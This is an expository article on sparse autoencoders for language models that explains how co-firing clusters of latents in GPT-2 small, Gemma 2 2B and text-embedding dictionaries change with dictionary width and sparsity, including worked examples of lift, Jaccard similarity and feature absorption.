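# How co-occurrence clusters of sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary width and sparsity

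## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary width and co-firing clusters

A language model such as GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in this vector rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than the vector has dimensions, so the properties overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory of superposition and the methods for undoing it. One of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues,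 2024) uses the term "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the "features" that the model itself may use, because the two may not coincide.

If latents fired independently, a researcher could interpret each one by itself. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested whether they do in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most latents appeared to, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than chance predicts. These clusters became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. Whether this makes the latents easier to interpret depends on what the extra latents do.

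### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into $M$ latent activations, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}$$

In the encoder, the matrix $E$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ produce one raw score per latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. A latent is active, or "fires", on a token if its value after $\sigma$ is nonzero, and that value is its strength. Each column of the matrix $D$ is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant offset $\mathbf{c}$.

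Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. $S$ grows with the number or the strength of the active latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the SAE may give up to have fewer of them. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the two aims as being in tension. This is because latents that fire on a large share of all tokens help reconstruction a great deal, but people can seldom interpret them.

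### Width, L0 and firing frequency

The width $M$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and is set before training. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

The choice of $\sigma$ determines how a researcher controls L0. The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, together with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent strengths. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0 only indirectly, so the researcher has to train the SAE to find out the resulting L0. The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of the latents that remain active, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives as one reason for the TopK design. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is $k$. A JumpReLU dictionary has a separate learned threshold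 for each latent and zeroes any score below it. Its penalty counts the active latents directly, but the researcher still has to tune $\lambda$ to reach a desired L0.

Width and L0 are separate settings, and Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small dictionaries over a grid of both. But researchers don't have to hold one fixed while changing the other, and ReLU dictionaries trained with the same $\lambda$ at different widths can have different L0s.

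The two numbers together fix how often the average latent fires. Let $p(i)$ be the fraction of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. One can count firings token by token, which gives L0 per token, or latent by latent, which gives the sum of all the $p(i)$. Both counts cover the same firings, so

$$\text{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p(i), \qquad \text{and the average of } p(i) \text{ is } \frac{\text{L0}}{M}.$$

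At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on about one in 10,500 in a dictionary of 524,288. Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies for dictionaries spanning this range at an L0 of about 50, and the bulk of the latents shifted towards rarer firing as the width grew. But a group of latents that fire extremely often persisted at every width, so the average does not describe a typical latent very well.

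### The two suites of dictionaries

Most of the evidence on clusters and width comes from two public collections. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of the clustering study, trained the first, a set of ReLU dictionaries, on the 768-dimensional activations that enter layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Clarke and colleagues use seven of them, with widths that double from 768 to 49,152. Bloom's training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, lists these runs and an eighth at 98,304. All eight used 300 million tokens of web text and an L1 coefficient of 0.00008. The logged reconstruction error fell from 0.025 at width 768 to 0.010 at width 49,152.

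Bloom used the same sparsity coefficient for every dictionary, so L0 was free to vary between them. Clarke and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token rose with width and then levelled off at around 30. To reduce noise, they ignored any GPT-2 latent with a strength below 1.5. According to the suite's model card, jbloom's *Feature Splitting SAEs*, the training method was identical to that of an earlier set of GPT-2 dictionaries. The release post for the earlier set, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports an L0 of 65 for the layer-8 dictionary of about 25,000 latents. The threshold probably accounts for much of the gap between 65 and 30, though the two sets come from different training runs.

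The second collection is Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. It contains over 2,000 JumpReLU dictionaries, counting every sparsity level. For the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running total that each layer adds to), the suite has every power of two from 16,384 to about a million latents, and each width comes in several versions with different L0. At 16,384 latents, L0 ranges from 22 to 445. Researchers can therefore vary sparsity at a fixed width, which the GPT-2 suite does not allow. Varying only the width takes more care, because the dictionaries from 16,384 to 524,288 latents share penalty coefficients, not L0 values, so researchers who want equal L0 have to pick the closest matches.

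Google has since extended the approach to its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Width and the target band for L0 are again separate choices. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists bands of 10–20, 30–60 and 90–150 active latents.

### Measuring co-firing

Two latents co-fire when both are active on the same token. An example with ten tokens and three latents, A, B and C, is enough to define the measures. A 1 means the latent fires on that token.

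| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Firing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The latents fire ten times in total on ten tokens, so L0 is 1. The width is 3 and the average firing rate is 1/3, which matches the formula.

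A and B co-fire on tokens 3, 4 and 5, which is an observed co-firing rate of 0.3. Latents that fire often will overlap by accident, though, so the rate needs a baseline. If A and B fired independently, the chance of finding both on a token would be the product of their rates, $p(A)\,p(B) = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. Clarke and colleagues compare observed rates with this expectation. Lift is the ratio of the two:

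$$\text{lift}(i,j) = \frac{p(i \text{ and } j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}, \qquad \text{lift}(A,B) = \frac{0.3}{0.2} = 1.5.$$

A lift of 1 means the two latents fire independently. A pair with a higher lift co-fires more often than chance predicts, and one with a lower lift co-fires less often. Real dictionaries contain both kinds, and many pairs co-fire far less often than expected.

Jaccard similarity leaves out the tokens on which neither latent fires. It divides the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. For A and B that is 3 tokens out of 6:

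$$J(A,B) = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

The same arithmetic for every pair gives:

| Pair | Observed rate | Expected rate | Lift | Jaccard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

Lift ranks A and C as the closest pair, while Jaccard similarity ranks A and B first. C fires only once, on a token where A is also active, so the two fire together at twice the expected rate. But A also fires on four tokens without C, which keeps their Jaccard similarity low. Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard for their clusters partly because a few latents in their data fire on a very large number of tokens, and they wanted to give less weight to overlap that arises only because one latent's tokens include all of another's.

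### From links to clusters

To find clusters, one builds a graph of the dictionary in which each point is a latent and each link joins two latents that co-fire, weighted by their Jaccard similarity. One then deletes every link whose weight is below a cut-off. A co-firing cluster is a group of two or more latents connected by the remaining links. A latent with no remaining links is an isolated latent. Prevalence is the fraction of all latents that belong to a cluster.

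With a cut-off of 0.4, only the link between A and B remains in the example, so A and B form a cluster, C is isolated, and the prevalence is 2/3. With a cut-off of 0.15, the link between A and C also remains. All three latents then form a single cluster because B and C are both linked to A, even though B and C never co-fire. If the links were weighted by lift instead, a cut-off of 1.8 would cluster A with C and isolate B.

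The clusters found therefore depend on the choice of cut-off. In a real dictionary, almost every latent has many weak links, so no separate clusters would be visible without pruning. Clarke and colleagues searched for a cut-off at which the largest connected group has at most 200 latents. The limit of 200 is a convention, and the cut-off that satisfies it depends on the graph, so it can differ between dictionaries.

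One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has eight latents. Seven of them each fire on a different day of the week. The eighth is a hub linked to the others, and it fires when a day's name has no leading space, so "Monday" at the start of a line activates both the hub and the Monday latent. On its own, the hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday. Its role becomes clear only when it is viewed with the other seven, which is the practical reason to study clusters.

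### Isolated or broken up?

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one latent in a narrow dictionary. For example, if the narrow dictionary has one latent for apostrophes, the wider one may have several, each for apostrophes in a particular kind of context.

Splitting could make a cluster disappear. Clarke and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a small dictionary with one latent for "red" and another for "circle", both of which fire on a red circle. A larger dictionary has room for a "red circle" latent that can fire alone, so the link between "red" and "circle" weakens and may drop below the cut-off.

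A wider dictionary that replaces a co-firing cluster with a single latent may have isolated a concept that the narrower one could only represent with several latents. It may instead have split two good concepts into combinations such as "red circle" and "red square". Anyone looking for "red" would then have to collect all of these latents, and the general "red" latent would fail to fire on some red things, a problem called absorption. Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty pushes wide dictionaries towards frequent combinations of old features at the expense of new ones, and they leave open whether that helps or hurts later uses. Some clusters may not represent separable concepts at all. There is a range of quantities between "some of" and "all of", for example, and extra latents might just cover that range more finely.

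The number of clusters alone cannot settle this. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with exactly one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent pointing in almost every direction, but its latents would have no interesting structure. No two latents would ever co-fire, so the dictionary would contain no clusters, but nobody would say it had isolated the model's concepts.

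## Measurements in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and text-embedding dictionaries

Nobody trains a dictionary near that extreme, so how clusters behave at the widths people use has to be measured. Clarke and colleagues started with Bloom's GPT-2 small dictionaries. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a request for funds to finish the project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom then proposed repeating the GPT-2 results on Gemma Scope. The Gemma measurements are therefore a planned reproduction on a larger model, with JumpReLU dictionaries instead of ReLU ones. They aren't an independent replication, because the same people ran the same pipeline both times.

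Bloom allowed that the clusters might not reflect anything in the language model. In a comment on the proposal, he compared SAEs to a microscope that researchers are still perfecting, which shows both real structure and scratches on the lens. He described the co-firing project as a look at one of the scratches.

### The pipeline

Clarke and colleagues ran 2.048 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small in batches of 4,096 and recorded which latents fired on each token. They applied a strength cut-off of 1.5, then kept only whether each latent had fired, so strength played no further part in the clustering. They don't derive the cut-off.

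For Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues changed their method to ignore all firings on start, end and padding markers when counting co-firing, because strong co-firing on the start marker had disrupted their first attempt. The same start marker opens every Gemma input, so all the latents that respond to it fire together there. If they rarely fire anywhere else, their sets of tokens are nearly the same and their Jaccard similarity is close to 1. Only a very high cut-off breaks up such a group, and a cut-off that high also deletes most ordinary links.

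Clarke and colleagues explain the contrast with GPT-2 by the absence of the start marker from the GPT-2 dictionaries' training data. But according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Gemma Scope excludes these markers too. If so, the two models probably differ because of which tokens were counted. The Gemma latents would also have been firing on a marker absent from their training data, which makes dropping it easier to defend.

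The next stage builds the co-occurrence graph. Before pruning, the latents with the most links had directions similar to the model's position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text. A latent that tracks position can fire on text about any subject, so it fires alongside many unrelated latents.

Clarke and colleagues found the 200-latent cut-off by binary search, which works because deleting links can only break groups apart, so the largest group never grows as the cut-off rises:

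1. Try a cut-off in the middle of the possible range.
2. If the largest group still has more than 200 latents, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue in the lower half.
3. Repeat until the range is very narrow.

Clarke and colleagues do not list the resulting cut-offs. They use the same limit of 200 for a dictionary of 768 latents as for one of 49,152, which is debatable.

In the last stage, Clarke and colleagues collected text that activates a given cluster's latents and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the latents' strengths vary most. This stage produced the examples, such as the days of the week, and has no effect on the counts. In Gemma, they clustered the 16,384-latent dictionaries at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21, and looked through the clusters of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret. They call this search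 non-exhaustive, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common each kind of cluster is.

### What happens as the dictionary widens

Clarke and colleagues published nearly all of their trends as plots. The only value they state in the text is the levelling-off near 30 active latents, so the rest of the table gives only directions. "Plot only" marks trends they plotted but did not describe.

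| Measure | Wider dictionary, GPT-2 small | Wider dictionary, Gemma 2 2B | Lower L0, Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latents active per token | Rises, then levels off near 30 | Plot only | Falls, by definition |
| Share of the dictionary active per token | Falls | Falls | Falls, at a fixed width |
| Co-firing rate of a pair | Falls at every step | Falls at every step | Plot only |
| Pairs that co-fire more than chance predicts | Fewer | Fewer | Plot only |
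| Mean cluster size | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Prevalence | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Plot only |
| L0 counted over clusters | Levels off | Plot only | Stays close to the L0 of latents |

The GPT-2 column comes from layer 8 and the Gemma co-firing comparison from layer 12. Clarke and colleagues do not name the layer or the widths used for the Gemma cluster plots, but the plots probably come from layer 12 too, since that layer has the full range of widths. Wider Gemma dictionaries were often trained on more tokens as well, so width is not the only thing that changes along the series. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which compares its own method with the layer-12 dictionaries, reports 4 billion training tokens for the narrowest, 8 billion for those from about 32,000 to 524,000 latents, and 16 billion for the widest.

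**Active latents per token.** In the GPT-2 small dictionaries, the number of latents active per token settles at around 30 as width increases. After that, each doubling of the width halves the share of the dictionary that fires on a token. At 49,152 latents, 30 active latents are about 0.06% of the dictionary. Before the count settles, both the width and the number of active latents change from one dictionary to the next.

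The observed co-firing rate fell with every increase in width in both models. This is close to inevitable, because if L0 stays at 30, doubling the width halves the average firing rate. Two average latents that fire independently then co-fire a quarter as often. In the GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 latents, two such latents would co-fire about 12 times in 2.048 million tokens. In the dictionary of 49,152, they would do so less than once.

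The spread around the baseline $p(i)\,p(j)$ is more informative. The observed rates covered a wider range than independence predicts, but the group above the baseline shrank as the width grew, which is the real evidence that latents in wider dictionaries fire more independently. The group below the baseline is harder to interpret for wide dictionaries. Observed counts are whole numbers, so if a pair has an expected count of 0.76, a count of zero is only weak evidence that the two latents fire together less often than chance. Clarke and colleagues also warn that very rare and possibly dead latents produce spikes in the plots for large dictionaries.

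**Cluster size.** They plotted two averages. One treats every isolated latent as a group of size one, and the other covers only clusters of two or more. The first average mixes two quantities. If a fraction $q$ of the latents belong to clusters, and the clusters have mean size $s$, then the dictionary contains $M(1-q)$ isolated latents and $Mq/s$ clusters. The average over all groups is

$$\bar{s}_{\text{all}} = \frac{M}{M(1-q) + Mq/s} = \frac{1}{1 - q + q/s}.$$

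Suppose that 10% of latents are in clusters and the mean cluster has ten latents (these numbers are invented). The average size of all groups, counting each isolated latent as a group of one, is then 1.10. Halving the cluster size to five lowers this average only to 1.09, whereas halving the prevalence to 5% lowers it to 1.05. So when most latents are isolated, this average depends mostly on prevalence. The average over clusters of two or more is the mean cluster size $s$. Both averages fell with width, and Clarke and colleagues found the decline clearest in the second, so the clusters themselves got smaller.

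**Prevalence.** The fraction of latents in clusters fell with width in both models, then levelled off. Clarke and colleagues describe the clusters as "fewer" in large dictionaries, which is true of the fraction but not necessarily of the number of clusters, $Mq/s$. Once $q$ stops falling, doubling $M$ at least doubles the number of clusters, and more than doubles it if $s$ is still shrinking. Widening the dictionary in that range should therefore produce more clusters, each of them smaller.

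Clarke and colleagues leave open whether the decline continues until all latents are independent or whether some co-firing is unavoidable. The plateau is mild evidence that some is unavoidable, though the plots only cover the widths they tried. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024), the abstract of an October 2024 talk, had already reported that latents co-fire more than chance predicts even in large dictionaries. Clarke thought feature splitting was the likely reason for the decline.

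### What happens as L0 falls

L0 varies twentyfold across the 16,384-latent Gemma dictionaries at layer 12, and the number of co-firing pairs varies much more. A token with 22 active latents has 231 co-firing pairs, and a token with 445 has 98,790. Clarke and colleagues report that mean cluster size fell as L0 fell over the available values. Their only other written statement about L0 and clusters compares latent L0 with cluster L0.

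For that comparison, they counted a cluster as active on a token if any of its latents fired, and an isolated latent as its own group. If 30 latents fire on a token, with two from one cluster, three from another and the rest isolated, then 27 groups are active. Cluster L0 is never higher than ordinary L0, and the two are equal when no two active latents share a cluster.

In Gemma, cluster L0 stayed close to ordinary L0 at every sparsity level, so describing a token by its active clusters instead of its active latents gives a list of almost the same length. The layer-12 dictionary that the SAELens library labels canonical has an L0 of about 80, so a typical token has roughly 3,200 pairs of co-firing latents. Because the two L0s are close, hardly any of those pairs lie inside a cluster. Clusters may still matter a lot for interpreting the latents inside them.

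Clarke and colleagues treat the effect of L0 as an open question. They expect sparser dictionaries to rely less on combinations of latents, and so to have fewer clusters of that type. In their one supporting example, a cluster for phrases such as "some of" appeared to form more distinct categories in a dictionary with an L0 of 22 than in one with an L0 of about 80.

Differences in L0 may also have affected the Gemma width results. Clarke and colleagues do not state the L0 of the dictionary they used at each width, and dictionaries that look comparable can differ in L0. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, includes layer-12 dictionaries with an L0 of 41 and 82 at a width of 16,384, and of 38 and 72 at about 65,000, the next width it tests. If the width sweep used pairs like these, the wider dictionaries were also slightly sparser. Given the L0 result, that alone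 would have made their clusters somewhat smaller.

The Gemma reproduction matched GPT-2 small less closely on cluster quality than on cluster counts. Its clusters were generally less interpretable, and the most active latents on the tokens that activate a cluster were less likely to belong to that cluster. Some latents that one would expect to co-fire did not. Clarke and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemma or its dictionaries caused these differences, and they suggested trying other models and SAE designs to find out.

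The importance of the clusters for interpretation is also less settled than the counts. Clarke wrote in the abstract of his talk that only some of the co-firing latents can be interpreted individually, while the later post describes the latents in clusters as largely interpretable on their own. Both judgements rest on reading examples, since nobody counted how many latents can be interpreted individually.

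### Feature families in text-embedding dictionaries

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped co-firing latents with a different method and in a different kind of model. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, and search engines use embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. O'Neill and colleagues embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, then trained separate TopK dictionaries on the two collections.

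Each abstract is one data point here, so two latents co-fire when both are active on the same abstract. This is looser than co-firing on a token. An abstract about classifying galaxies with neural networks can activate a latent for galaxies and another for neural networks, even though no single word in it concerns both.

O'Neill and colleagues focus on three dictionaries, SAE16, SAE32 and SAE64, named for their number of active latents. Their widths are 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 respectively. The researchers look in each dictionary for "feature families", each made up of one general parent latent and several more specific children.

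They first discard latents that are hard to label. GPT-4o writes a short label for each latent from the abstracts that activate it most, and GPT-4o mini uses the label to predict whether the latent fires on unseen abstracts. They keep only latents whose predictions score at least 0.8 on each of two accuracy measures.

For the rest, let $f_i$ be the number of abstracts on which latent $i$ fires, and $C_{ij}$ the number on which $i$ and $j$ both fire. The normalised co-occurrence is

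$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is the fraction of latent $i$'s abstracts on which $j$ fires too, so it depends on the order of the two latents. The ten-token example from the previous section shows how it differs from Jaccard similarity. Latent C fired on one token, and A fired on that token and four others. Starting from C the value is 1, because A is active every time C is. Starting from A it is 0.2. Their Jaccard similarity is also 0.2.

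The normalisation of O'Neill and colleagues thus gives the highest possible score, in one direction, to the pairs that Clarke and colleagues wanted Jaccard similarity to play down. The clustering method tends to prune pairs that the family method treats as clear examples of parent and child, so families and clusters shouldn't be read as measurements of the same thing.

The rest of the construction goes as follows.

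1. Delete every link with a normalised co-occurrence below 0.1.
2. From the remaining links, build a maximum spanning tree. This connects the latents through the strongest available links without forming any loops.
3. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often, so that it runs from general to specific.
4. Start at each latent that has no incoming link, and collect everything reachable from it. This is a family.
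5. Remove the parents, build a new tree and repeat, for three rounds in all. The later rounds find smaller families inside the bigger ones.
6. Drop near-duplicates, which are families whose members overlap by more than 0.6 (the shared latents divided by all latents in either family).

If the families are real groups, latents in the same family should co-fire much more than latents in different families. O'Neill and colleagues measured this by dividing the average co-occurrence within families by the average outside them. They also calculated a parent–child ratio, which compares how often children co-fire with their parent with how often they co-fire with each other. The family sizes in the table are medians.

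| Papers | Dictionary | Width | Family size | Parent–child ratio | Within-family to outside ratio | Share of latents in clean families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astrophysics | SAE16 | 3,072 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 0.36 |
| Astrophysics | SAE32 | 6,144 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 0.31 |
| Astrophysics | SAE64 | 9,216 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning | SAE16 | 3,072 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.23 |
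| Machine learning | SAE32 | 6,144 | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 0.30 |
| Machine learning | SAE64 | 9,216 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 0.41 |

In the smallest astrophysics dictionary, child latents co-fire with their parent about eleven times as often as with one another. This pattern is much weaker for machine learning and nearly disappears in SAE64.

In both collections, latents in the same family co-fire five to eight times as often as latents in different families in SAE16, and only about twice as often in SAE64. This appears to agree with the token-level result, where groups of co-firing latents also stand out less in bigger dictionaries. But SAE64 is three times as wide as SAE16 and has four times as many active latents, so the comparison can't separate the effects of width and sparsity.

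The fall in the ratio seems related to how often latents fire. The ratio changes little between SAE16 and SAE32, which have the same average firing rate, L0/$M$, of one abstract in 192 (16/3,072 and 32/6,144). It drops sharply between SAE32 and SAE64, where the rate rises by a third to one in 144 and latents therefore overlap more by chance. That increase seems too small to produce the whole drop, and three dictionaries are too few to settle the question.

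Other columns do not fit the idea that groups dissolve. The median family grows slightly, from five or six latents to seven, whereas Clarke and colleagues found that clusters shrink with width. They also found bigger clusters at higher L0, so the rise in L0 could explain the difference. The share of latents in clean families, the closest measure here to prevalence, falls for astrophysics and rises for machine learning. A family counts as clean if it passes the labelling test, so this share partly measures how well GPT-4o can describe the latents. O'Neill and colleagues found that labels predict firing better in dictionaries with fewer latents and lower L0, so the test may filter families differently as the dictionaries grow.

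They also computed a version of the within-family ratio that accounts for activation strength, and it varies even less consistently. For astrophysics it goes from 5.47 to 5.87 and then drops to 3.05. For machine learning it rises from 0.89 to 1.07 to 2.57. A value below 1 is a poor result, because it means that latents in the same family had less strength-weighted overlap than latents in different families. O'Neill and colleagues say that their low-scoring families appear to be mostly spurious.

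O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16, 32, 64 and 128 active latents at each of five widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, but reported the family statistics only for these three dictionaries. Statistics for the whole grid would have separated the effect of width from that of L0. They did report reconstruction error for the whole grid, and it depends more on L0 than on width. With 16 active latents, tripling the width from 3,072 to 9,216 lowers the normalised error on the astrophysics abstracts from 0.226 to 0.198. Raising the active latents from 16 to 64 at width 3,072 lowers it from 0.226 to 0.142.

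Among the grid's dictionaries with 16 active latents, more than 1,100 latents of the 3,072-wide dictionary (over a third) have a close match in both the 6,144-wide and the 9,216-wide dictionaries, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their directions. The number drops sharply in dictionaries with more active latents, so the effect of width on a dictionary's contents depends on L0.

### Replications and related measurements since 2024

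No one appears to have published a replication of the cluster trends on Gemma Scope 2 or any other suite from 2025 or 2026, though suitable dictionaries exist. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries for a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, at widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents and in three L0 bands. Running the pipeline on all twelve combinations at one layer would give a table of results by width and L0, which neither Clarke and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues produced.

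*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) is the closest study in design, but it measures how reliably a latent fires on new text similar to the text that normally activates it, not how latents co-occur. It covers 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Clarke and colleagues used for their co-firing comparison. The widths run from about 65,000 to a million latents and L0 from 20 to 200, and each setting varies while the other stays roughly fixed.

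Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at the narrowest width to 0.85–0.87 at the widest. At a fixed width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after controlling for how often the latents fire. Cluster size also falls with greater width and lower L0. The two may be connected, because a latent that misses some of the text it should respond to will also miss some of its co-firings, which would weaken its links. Nobody seems to have tested this.

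*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a second piece of related work, suggests that latents can keep firing together as a dictionary gets wider. The paper studies the whole set of latents active on an input. In one experiment, it uses a toy model with 70 known features and records which latents fire when each feature appears alone and when two appear together. If the dictionary had a separate latent for the combination, like the "red circle" latent in Clarke and colleagues' example, the set active for the pair should differ from the union of the two individual sets. In sufficiently wide dictionaries, the two closely matched, so the latents for the two features went on firing together and were not replaced by a merged latent. However, these dictionaries had more than enough latents for the 70 known features. The number of features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B is unknown, and even a million latents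 may be too few to represent them all.

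## The view that wider dictionaries fragment concepts

On the fragmentation view, latents in wide dictionaries stop firing together because the sparsity penalty rewards specific latents that can fire alone, whether or not they match the model's concepts. As the clusters disappear, the concepts behind them become harder to find.

Sometimes the merged concepts are unrelated, as with the "red circle" latent. In absorption, one concept is a special case of the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so a latent for "short" can also represent that fact, and the general "starts with S" latent can stay inactive. Absorption is better studied, and it is easier to analyse because the specific concept never appears without the general one.

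### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let $\mathbf{p}$ (the parent) and $\mathbf{c}$ (the child) be two directions in the model's activations, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The child occurs only when the parent does. On a token with both, the activation vector is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, and a dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

$$\text{two latents:}\quad 1\cdot\mathbf{p} + 1\cdot\mathbf{c}, \qquad \text{L1} = 2,\quad \text{L0} = 2$$

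$$\text{one merged latent:}\quad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{L1} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41,\quad \text{L0} = 1$$

The division by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the merged latent's direction length 1, as every latent's direction must have. Both versions rebuild the token perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged latent whether the penalty measures strength or counts active latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for features of any strength. For strengths $a$ and $b$, the L1 penalty is $a + b$ when the latents are separate and $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ when they are merged, which is always less. A TopK dictionary has no penalty term, but merging frees one of its $k$ slots, which can then be used to reduce the error elsewhere.

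The merged latent already contains $\mathbf{p}$, so the parent latent has to be off whenever the child is present. A single set of encoder weights can do this. If the parent latent's score is $(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{c})\cdot\mathbf{x}$, it equals 1 when the parent appears alone and 0 when both appear, so the latent now means "parent, but not this child".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and proved a version with degrees. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 gives the share of the parent's direction that the child latent has taken over. Their proof doesn't rescale the child latent's direction to length 1, so the cost of a token with both features falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. With the rescaling, the cost is

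$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. The saving is smaller than in their proof, but the conclusion survives, because more absorption always means a lower L1.

Chanin and colleagues also showed absorption in a toy model with four orthogonal features and a dictionary of four latents. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly. But when one of the rarer features fired only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent combined the two features' directions. At these rates, full absorption lowers the pair's average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and their L1 from 0.30 to 0.27.

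Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied. With both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22, as the formula above gives for $\delta = 0.78$. With the parent at 0.75, its latent did not fire. A partly absorbed parent latent still fires weakly, so a strength cut-off like the one Clarke and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small could delete a parent–child co-firing link that absorption had only weakened.

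### One concept in three stages

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a text contains 7,000 weekday names, 1,000 for each day. The model represents each name as the sum of a "weekday" direction and a direction for the particular day, where all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| | One broad latent | Parent with seven children | Full absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
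| Latents in use | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Latents active per name | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 per name | 1 | 2 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Squared error per name | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent–child Jaccard similarity | – | 1/7 | – |
| Co-firing clusters | None | One, with eight latents | None |

A narrow dictionary has room only for a general weekday latent, which does not distinguish between the days. A wider dictionary keeps this parent latent and adds one for each day. In a text with 7,000 weekday names, 1,000 for each day, the parent fires on all of them and the Monday latent on 1,000, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/7. The day latents never fire together, so they are connected only through the parent, and pruning removes those connections unless the cut-off is below 1/7. With full absorption, each day latent includes the weekday direction and the parent no longer fires.

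The number of clusters for this concept therefore rises from zero to one and falls back to zero. In the co-firing graph, the last stage looks like successful isolation because it consists of seven isolated, easily labeled latents. But the dictionary has lost its latent for "weekday", and counting clusters cannot detect this loss.

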